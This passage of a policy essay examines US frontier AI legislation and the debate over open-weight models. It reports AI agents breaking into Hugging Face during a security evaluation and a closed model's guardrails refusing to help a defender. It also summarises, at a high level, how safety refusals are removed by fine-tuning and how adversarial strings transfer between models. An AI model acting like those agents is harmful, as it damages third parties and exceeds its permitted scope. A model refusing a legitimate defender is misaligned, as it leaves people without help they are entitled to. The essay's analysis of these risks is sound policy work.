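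The strongest answer to Howard is that the imbalance of power exists even without a licence. No law made OpenAI keep GPT-4's weights to itself. If a company has already chosen to keep its model secret, abolishing the regulator would leave it with the same advantage over the public, and nobody would be entitled to inspect the model. Howard's argument would support a law that forced companies to publish their weights, but he did not propose one. A regulator with a right to information would narrow the gap between company and government that worried him.

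This answer fails when a rule stops a willing developer from publishing. Howard quotes Anderljung and colleagues as saying that it "may be prudent" to keep dangerous capabilities out of open-source models until developers can deploy them safely. Such a rule would deny people access they would otherwise have had, so its supporters must show that preventing the danger is worth that loss.

Later evidence also counts against his claim that training is harmless. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security evaluation the month before. Howard could reply that running an evaluation is a use of the model. But then rules on use would have to cover what developers do internally, which would leave little difference between regulating use and regulating development.

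### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In August 2024 California's legislature passed the first American bill of this kind, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill did not require a licence, but developers would have had to write and publish a safety plan, protect the weights against theft, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that judged it badly.

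The bill did not cover small developers. A company that adapted another developer's covered model took on the duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the adaptation. The original developer also had to take reasonable care that modified versions were safe, which was a problem for open-weight models. Legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but a company such as Meta would still have had to consider what strangers might do with its weights. Many advocates of open models thought this would discourage developers from publishing them.

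Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The bill protected small companies by covering only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message, Newsom objected to this limit because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

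Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. It keeps the compute threshold but drops the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown duty and the compulsory audit. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, mainly publishing a report when they release a model and telling the state about serious incidents. The text on Counsel Stack defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The law makes no exception for open-weight models, but it does not prevent developers from publishing weights.

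New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. The final version also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents. Illinois has since passed a law that also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

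| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | California | California | New York | United States |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
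| Power to stop a release | Ban on unreasonable risks | None | None | Emergency orders |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not passed |

The state laws share one part of the 2023 proposal, reporting to the government. Neither New York nor California can refuse a company permission to train or release a model, which is the power Howard feared most. A safety researcher could fairly call the laws weak for the same reason. A developer that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it has largely done what the law requires.

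### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill goes further than the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft in June 2026 and turned its safety provisions into a separate bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report with each release and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer counts as "large" if, over the past three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it, and report their internal risks to the government every three months. The "very large" developers in the table would also need an independent organisation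 to continuously assess whether their precautions are good enough.

The bill requires licences only for the independent organisations that audit large developers. The developers themselves would have to register, name their main owners and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, with a penalty of $10,000 for each day without registration. Registration resembles a licence, but the official in charge cannot refuse a company that files a truthful statement and pays. The blogger thezvi, who had not yet read the whole bill, wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* of a "full licensing scheme" for the richest companies, which is accurate only for their auditors.

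Open-weight developers would have the same duties as others of their size. Publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, so a company that released them later might need a new risk assessment and report. The bill also adds the computation used in a model's original training run to that of any fine-tuning a developer applies. On one reading, a small start-up that adapts a downloaded frontier model would become a frontier developer and have to produce a report with each release. SB 53 has nearly the same wording.

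The text allows the regulator only to raise the thresholds, though some defenders of open models fear that a future regulator could lower them to cover open models. This limit should reassure small developers, but it creates a safety problem. As training methods improve, developers can produce an equally dangerous model with less computation, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

#### Power to suspend a model

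The bill's strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning if the danger seems too urgent to give one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding. Each day of violation could cost a company $10 million, and anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for ten years.

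This power addresses one of the safety researchers' complaints about the state laws, but it also gives one political appointee a great deal of authority. Except in constitutional cases, no court could block a provisional order before a final one replaced it, so a company might lose a month and a half of business before a court could step in. The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as any "present or impending" one. Since a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable danger, a model could arguably pose a "present" risk even if the expected harm were years away.

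The bill does contain some protection against abuse. The Secretary must inform Congress of each order within three days, publish final orders and give written reasons. A developer can demand a hearing at which the government must prove its case. The section would also be the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. This would prevent improvised controls like the one thezvi mentions, when the government cited export rules to briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. However, officials could still claim to be acting for some other reason.

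An order has much less effect on open weights. It binds the developer and those who knowingly work with the developer, so the government could stop a company from distributing a model, but strangers who had already downloaded it could keep running it.

#### Which state laws would survive

In return for national rules, the bill's ninth section would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting where these concern catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, and enforce general laws such as those on consumer protection and civil rights. The section does not make clear whether the word "new" exempts existing state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office has said the frontier safety laws of California,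 New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

The June draft's limits on the states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July bill's limits have no end date, although a Utah legislator still attacked a three-year limit at a debate reported in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. A permanent restriction makes that objection stronger, though the July bill covers a narrower set of laws.

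Ethics researchers have a further reason for concern because the FRONTIER Act's public reports cover catastrophes and basic facts about a model, not data workers' pay, copied work or electricity. The wider June draft would have overridden California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office named AB 2013 as one of the laws the draft would affect. Gebru and her colleagues had asked for such summaries, among other disclosures, in 2023. By overriding AB 2013, a federal safety law could have left the public with less information than before.

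Safety researchers doubt that the government would enforce the bill. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have to write most of the rules. If this official did nothing, the federal Attorney General could still sue a company that published no safety framework, so thezvi overstated the problem in worrying that nobody else could act. State attorneys general, however, could sue only after joining a scheme whose rules the Under Secretary "may" write but does not have to.

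#### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The bill had not passed by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July with three sponsors from each party and referred to two House committees. Obernolte told Saxena's outlet in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, but the Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections.

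On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that it would replace the limit on state laws with a "floor", so that states could keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones. The article also raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The new version would also let officials order a company to correct poor safeguards before any emergency. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The July bill will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it in any case.

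### What compliance costs firms of different sizes

The claim that only large companies can afford to obey such laws depends on fixed costs. Writing a safety framework takes about as many lawyers and engineers at a small company as at a large one, so the small company spends a larger share of its revenue on it.

The figure the industry cites most often comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions. The figure does not measure what any developer would pay.

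The following figures are therefore illustrative. Suppose the full set of duties costs $2 million a year for staff, tests and an outside audit, and a lighter set, with only release and incident reports, costs $200,000. The table gives each cost as a share of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Full duties for everyone | Full duties only above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 1% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.04% |
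| $501 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Without a threshold, the cost is a tenth of revenue for the company earning $20 million, 25 times the share for the company earning $500 million. A threshold like SB 53's lowers the smaller company's cost to a hundredth of its revenue. A company's cost then rises by $1.8 million as soon as its revenue crosses the threshold, but at that size the increase is less than half a per cent of revenue and would hardly discourage it from growing.

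The FRONTIER Act shows why the type of threshold matters. The bill treats a company as a large developer only if it meets both a revenue threshold, measured over three years, and a threshold of $1 billion spent on AI. A company earning $20 million a year would pass the revenue threshold, with $60 million over three years, and only the spending threshold would exclude it. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion of its investors' money but sold nothing would have only the lightest routine duties. This is backwards from a safety point of view, because a secretive laboratory with no customers could be as dangerous as a successful company, and outsiders would know less about it.

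Compliance also costs little compared with training. The full $2 million in compliance costs would add 2 per cent to the bill for a $100 million training run. The price of computing keeps far more companies away from the frontier than paperwork does. A licence could be a much larger obstacle, because a company whose application is rejected or delayed for a year may lose its whole investment.

### Evidence from privacy and accounting rules

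The best-known evidence that regulation can favour large firms comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the use of personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers, and they tended to drop the smaller ones. Market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative to their competitors.

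Both changes had faded across the whole market by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The study therefore supports the claim about entrenchment, but it does not show that privacy law gave two companies permanent control of the market.

Only part of this applies to frontier AI. The GDPR covered businesses of every size, while the American frontier laws exempt small developers from most duties. The GDPR also applied to a market with many small suppliers, whereas a few companies led frontier AI before any of these laws existed. But large AI companies could gain in the same way Google and Facebook did. A website that fears a fine may prefer a famous supplier, and a hospital or bank might likewise prefer an AI company with a licensed auditor. Small developers would then lose customers because they are exempt from an audit that buyers have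 come to expect.

American accounting law is a closer comparison for the cost of audits. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for the largest. This is a real case of the pattern in the first column of the table, and it suggests that exempting small firms from compulsory audits is worthwhile.

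The GDPR and the accounting rules provide little evidence about licences, because they regulate how companies behave without requiring them to get permission to operate. Howard's warning about a licensing board could be correct even if disclosure laws turned out to be harmless.

### Lobbying for and against the rules

The large AI companies have supported some rules and opposed others, which suggests they do not expect every rule to help them. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. The following year, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which required no licence, and wrote in a letter that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for major changes, and after the legislature made many of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits likely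 outweighed its costs. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

The opposition has continued. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

As in Brussels, the companies have tried to influence the rules they face. The journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the bills in New York and Illinois before they passed, so a federal law modelled on them would meet less resistance. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called this "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws become a national standard before Congress acts. By July 2026 Altman was telling reporters that federal auditing "makes a lot of sense", but that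 the "right version" of any compulsory testing mattered a lot.

If the leading companies did capture these laws, they got weaker duties for themselves rather than higher barriers for smaller rivals. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, and again between the two versions of the RAISE Act, legislators removed the bans on dangerous releases, which would have restricted the leading companies most, and kept or added exemptions for smaller ones. Lobbying is not the only possible cause, since Newsom's academic advisers had also recommended transparency, and a governor may simply sign what seems practical.

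The argument over state laws is similar. Software trade groups supported the June draft of the federal law, while the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised its limits on the states, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, says that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most. He may be right, but a single set of rules would also save CCIA's members money and let them concentrate their lobbying on one legislature instead of fifty.

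The boldest proposal for licences by late 2026 came from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state and a critic of concentrated power. She wants AI companies to obtain federal charters that they must renew every ten years, with approval from Congress for any company worth $1 billion or more. A chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. Howard assumed that a licence would protect the companies that already had one, whereas Jayapal would use it to break them up. Her plan would still let politicians decide who may build AI, and the companies with the most to lose would have a strong incentive to lobby them.

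## The dispute over open-weight models

The disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois do not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. Some AI safety researchers see this as a serious gap, while many people who fear concentrated power think the legislators got it right.

### What a downloader can do

Someone who uses a hosted model sends a request to the developer's computers and receives an answer. The developer can refuse the request, record it, suspend the user's account or replace the model. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machine or a rented one, and the developer can no longer do any of these things.

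*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how a malicious user could misuse a model after downloading it. The user can leave out safety filters that run outside the model. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, to undo the refusals that the developer trained into the weights or to add dangerous abilities. Access to the weights also makes it easier to find strings of text that defeat the safeguards. Researchers who found such strings using two open models discovered that the strings also worked against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, so publishing one model can expose weaknesses in others.

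All this costs far less than training a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, and that answering a 750-word prompt with it cost 0.2 to 6 cents. Many users do not have to fine-tune a model themselves, because other people post copies of popular models with the refusals already removed. Catherine Flick, an ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, explained in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that removing refusals makes a model answer more requests but does not make it more capable.

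In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) objects that hosted models share this weakness. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and researchers used this access to strip the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes that restricting weights misses the real vulnerability. But OpenAI could inspect those examples, close the account and delete the altered model, which no developer can do once someone has downloaded the weights and altered them on their own computer.

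A developer cannot undo an open-weight release. It can take down its own download page and ask hosting sites to do the same, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later somebody leaked them. A developer who finds a flaw after release can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

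### The case for restricting the most capable models

Seger and colleagues wrote that publishing software and AI models had so far done much more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 probably could not yet cause the most extreme damage. But they expected models soon that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and they thought developers should not publish some of these, "at least not initially".

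Much of the case against releasing model weights rests on a difference between models and ordinary software. When a programmer publishes code, other people can find its flaws and write fixes for users to install, so openness tends to help defenders more than attackers. A flaw in a model is harder to find and repair because it lies somewhere in billions of numbers that no human wrote. Studying the flaw takes time and money, and the repair may not work. Meanwhile, an attacker needs to find only one request that the model answers badly.

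They also argued that developers could provide most of the benefits of openness more safely by releasing models in stages, giving researchers deeper access than ordinary customers, and letting the public take part in decisions about the models. These alternatives are weaker safeguards against concentrated power than they look, because each depends on the developer's continuing consent. A company might not renew access for a researcher who publishes an embarrassing result, but a researcher who has downloaded the model can keep studying it without the company's permission.

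### Marginal risk, step by step

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, answered that earlier warnings had mostly skipped a question. Showing that an open model can help with a crime is not enough, because a search engine or a closed model might help just as much. The 25 authors, who included employees of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk:

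1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with existing tools or with closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

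Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. One had shown that language models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but much of the same information was on the public internet. Two other studies available at the time had found that access to a language model gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over internet access alone. Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the six studies did not establish an added danger, not that they were wrong.

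The framework can also count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, which people could already make with image-editing software. Open image models made this much easier, because anyone could fine-tune a model on photographs of a particular person and share the result with people who had no technical skill. Victims had already come forward, and the models ran on ordinary laptops, so nobody could stop their spread. The researchers judged this marginal risk considerable. The clearest harm they found from open weights was therefore already happening, and it was the kind that AI ethics researchers study, which complicates any alliance between those researchers and the defenders of open models.

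Safety researchers have good reasons not to treat the framework as conclusive. It covers deliberate misuse but not loss of control, which Kapoor and colleagues set aside as speculative. They also acknowledged that it cannot account for unforeseen dangers and does not weigh risks against benefits.

Another difficulty is that the baseline changes with each release, because a public model becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next one. Suppose each new open model increases the number of people able to carry out some attack by 10 per cent. Each release looks tolerable on its own, but after ten releases the number is about 2.6 times what it was. A regulator using the framework would need to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

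### Applying the framework to cyberattack

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also assessed one cyber threat, the automated search for software flaws, and judged its marginal risk low. Much of their reasoning needs revision after 2026.

The threat has grown since 2024, when they considered tools that find flaws for a human attacker to exploit. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face themselves. The agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, so the incident is not direct evidence about open weights, but it shows what open models may be able to do later.

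The existing risk includes automated attack tools that long predate language models, and attackers need only one flaw while defenders must guard against all of them. Closed models add to this risk because their safeguards sometimes fail, and those safeguards can also hinder defenders. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's guardrails could not identify Hugging Face as the defender (the report also appears as Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*). The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly". Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but this is still a concrete case of an open-weight model helping a defender when a closed model did not.

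On the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals were successfully using open models to find flaws. By October 2026, the best open model was only about half a year behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a downloadable model as capable as the agents in the July incident could appear in early 2027, or later if OpenAI had not yet released the models involved. This evidence concerns what open models can do and does not show that anyone has used them to commit crimes.

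Defence is possible because the owner of a system can search it for flaws before an attacker does, using source code and activity records that outsiders lack. Kapoor and colleagues thought this would favour defenders. It probably does for a bank with a large security team, but a small hospital that runs old software may never install a fix, even if someone else finds the flaw quickly.

The 2024 analysis also assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that the balance between them would not shift dramatically as models improved. The first assumption can still hold as long as defenders can use the strongest closed models, which is one purpose of gated access. The second looks much less safe. The analysis therefore no longer justifies calling the marginal risk low, though nobody has shown how large that risk now is.

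### From monitoring to talk of a ban

American policy at first followed the marginal-risk approach. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on open weights, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open models then available or to rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing danger, and prepare to act if they appeared.

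President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan of that July encouraged developers to publish open models. In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The administration then considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of copying American models. These discussions were as much about trade and rivalry with China as about marginal risk, and a ban on Chinese models would remove a cheap competitor whether or not the models were dangerous.

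The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Gomes points out that this approach leaves a gap, because removing a model's safeguards takes so little computation that the person who does it takes on no duties as a developer, even though that change may matter more for safety than any other made after release.

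### What open weights leave concentrated, and what they give

Some of the people most worried about concentrated power dispute the argument that open weights disperse it. *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a *Nature* paper by Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), divides an AI system into the model, the data, the labour, the software frameworks and the computing power. Publishing weights opens only the model, so a company that wants to train a rival still has to buy or rent scarce chips, assemble a huge dataset, and pay people to label examples and rate answers. In a 2023 draft quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), the three researchers described the necessary resources as "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

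They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but conclude that it does not by itself reduce the concentration of power, and that companies often use the language of openness to strengthen their position. Seger and colleagues, who come from the other side of the dispute, describe how a developer can benefit from publishing a model by putting outsiders' improvements into its own products without paying for them.

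Figures on computing power support the critics. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with such chips. Kapoor and colleagues, though sympathetic to open models, also thought open weights were unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing.

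Open weights are still useful to people without a data centre. Researchers need them to study a model's internal workings, and others can use their own copy to repeat an experiment after a company has retired its hosted version. Researchers who investigate how a model picked up a bias also need the training data, which most developers of open models keep private. Open weights also don't reveal how much a company paid its data workers or whose writing it copied, so they meet only a small part of what Gebru and her colleagues asked for in 2023.

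Small firms benefit from open-weight models mostly because they avoid the expense of training and can adapt a finished model to their own records without sending them to a supplier. Two days before the larger companies' letter of July 2026, an association of start-ups wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 firms that wanted to keep access to foreign open models. AI Central's newsletter article *Cui Bono* reports that the association called this access a matter of commercial survival.

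Countries outside the United States and China have perhaps the strongest case for open-weight models. Gomes argues that most of them cannot train a frontier model and, without open models, must send their citizens' data to foreign providers, whereas smaller versions of open models run on ordinary servers. Hosted models are becoming much cheaper, but a low price does not help a government whose supplier cuts it off. These governments might therefore value the fact that released weights cannot be withdrawn, which worries safety researchers, though they would still depend on American or Chinese developers for the next model.

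The limits that Widder and colleagues describe also make open weights less dangerous in one respect. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that its author, who worries about AI takeover, and others opposed OpenAI's plan in 2016 to publish its work. They expected advances to be algorithms that anyone could use to run their own frontier lab. In practice, a downloader can use a model but rarely has the computing power to build a better one. Critics who discount the public benefit of open weights because chips stay concentrated should also accept that this concentration limits what a malicious downloader can do.

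### The open-weights letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter defending open weights. They asked the American government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked it not to confuse theft with distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the letter's text and list of signatories, showed more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August.

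The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that if the world had only a few closed models, the failure of one could harm everyone. Like many supporters of open weights, they compared them with open-source software, which many people can check and repair. Hindustan Times objected that someone who downloads weights gets the finished network without the training data or recipe, and cannot read it line by line as a programmer reads code. Seger and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in 2023, and the letter does not address it.

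Most of the signatories would profit from what they asked for. Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of open models would increase sales of Nvidia's chips. The Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026) reported in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion over five years developing open-weight models. 吕 also analysed the motives of several other signatories, and the table draws partly on that analysis.

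| Signatories | Commercial interest in open weights |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Dell | Organisations that run their own models need chips and servers |
| Microsoft, Amazon | They rent out computers for running models, and Microsoft becomes less dependent on OpenAI |
| Meta | Free models undercut the subscriptions its rivals sell |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | The start-ups they invest in avoid the cost of training |
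| Hugging Face | It hosts open models |
| Palantir | It is building custom open-weight models with Nvidia for American government agencies |

Nvidia's place on the list fits the argument of Widder and colleagues especially well. The company can welcome hundreds of competing models because it is the leading seller of the chips that nearly all of them run on. If the state widened access to computing power, as the letter requests, it would also be helping to pay for Nvidia's products.

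Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had refused. Both companies still depended on selling access to closed models, but signing required little of them because the letter does not commit anyone to publishing weights.

#### Anthropic's reasons

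Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, a danger he thought did not depend on whether the weights were public. His second fear was that people would use models for cyber or biological attacks. He wrote that open weights could increase this risk, but that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

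He proposed stricter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and increase competition, but not that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

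Amodei and the signatories disagree about the fifth step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework, and they may both be right about different threats. Software companies can sometimes send out a fix within days, so rough equality between attackers and defenders may be tolerable in cybersecurity, but there is no such quick fix for an epidemic. Amodei sensibly wants to settle the matter by testing each model, but he does not say in his statement what would happen to an open model that failed. The developer of a closed model could add safeguards and apply again, but any user can remove the safeguards from an open one. A test that applied equally to both would therefore in practice forbid publishing models above some level of capability. Amodei mentions research, partly Anthropic's own, into training methods that might make open models safer. Until such methods work reliably, his proposal differs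 little from a ban on the most capable open models.

*Astral Codex Ten* also says that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, at which point his praise for harmless open models would no longer apply to the best of them.

#### The charge of a safety cartel

Critics noticed that Anthropic's safety proposals also suit its business. AI Central argues that chip controls and action against distillation would protect the money Anthropic has spent on training. Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let AI companies "form a safety cartel". He thought many of their fears were genuine, but pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic have little to protect them from cheaper rivals as they prepare to sell shares to the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,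 quotes an earlier complaint by the computer scientist Andrew Ng that some large companies were lobbying for licences because they would rather not compete with open source.

Von Thun still wants public authorities to set the rules for developers, as under the European AI Act, and competition law to stop companies from locking in their customers. He also opposes closing the market to Chinese models.

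The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Action against distillation protects Anthropic directly, and restrictions on chips weaken its Chinese competitors. Compulsory testing would burden Anthropic too, though less than it would burden a developer of open models. But Amodei rejected the measure that would most clearly have helped Anthropic's sales, a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, while officials were considering it. He could have kept silent or, like OpenAI, signed the letter without losing anything by it. Tom's Hardware cites an earlier Axios report that both companies had been warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open models that same month, so OpenAI's signature is weaker evidence of its intentions than Anthropic's refusal is of Anthropic's.

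The commercial interests on the other side are at least as large. They do not refute Nvidia's arguments, just as Anthropic's interests do not refute Amodei's, but they are a reason to want evidence on marginal risk from someone who sells neither chips nor subscriptions.

### How far open models lag behind

The danger and benefit of open models both depend on how soon they can do what the best closed models already do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a newer estimate, dated 16 October, which covers only cyber tasks and shows a longer lag.

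| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier figure | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | General capability | Just over 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
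| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks, led by Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates do not clearly show whether the gap is growing. Mozilla, which signed the July letter, described the gap as narrowing, while Epoch's average rose from three months to four. Interconnects AI, a publication that also signed the letter, warns that Epoch and the American government's testing centre run every model in the same simple set-up. Developers train their models to work with particular coding tools, so such tests may miss part of what a model can do. Developers can also train models to do well on well-known public tests, which would make a weaker model look closer to the frontier than it is.

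The lag of about half a year between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find serious flaws in common software in January, an open-weight model with the same ability may arrive by July. Until then, software companies can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their own products, and governments can test it to learn what criminals will soon be able to do. This works only if defenders have access to the closed model and act on what they find. The lag helps much less in biology, where Amodei expects the defence to take years.

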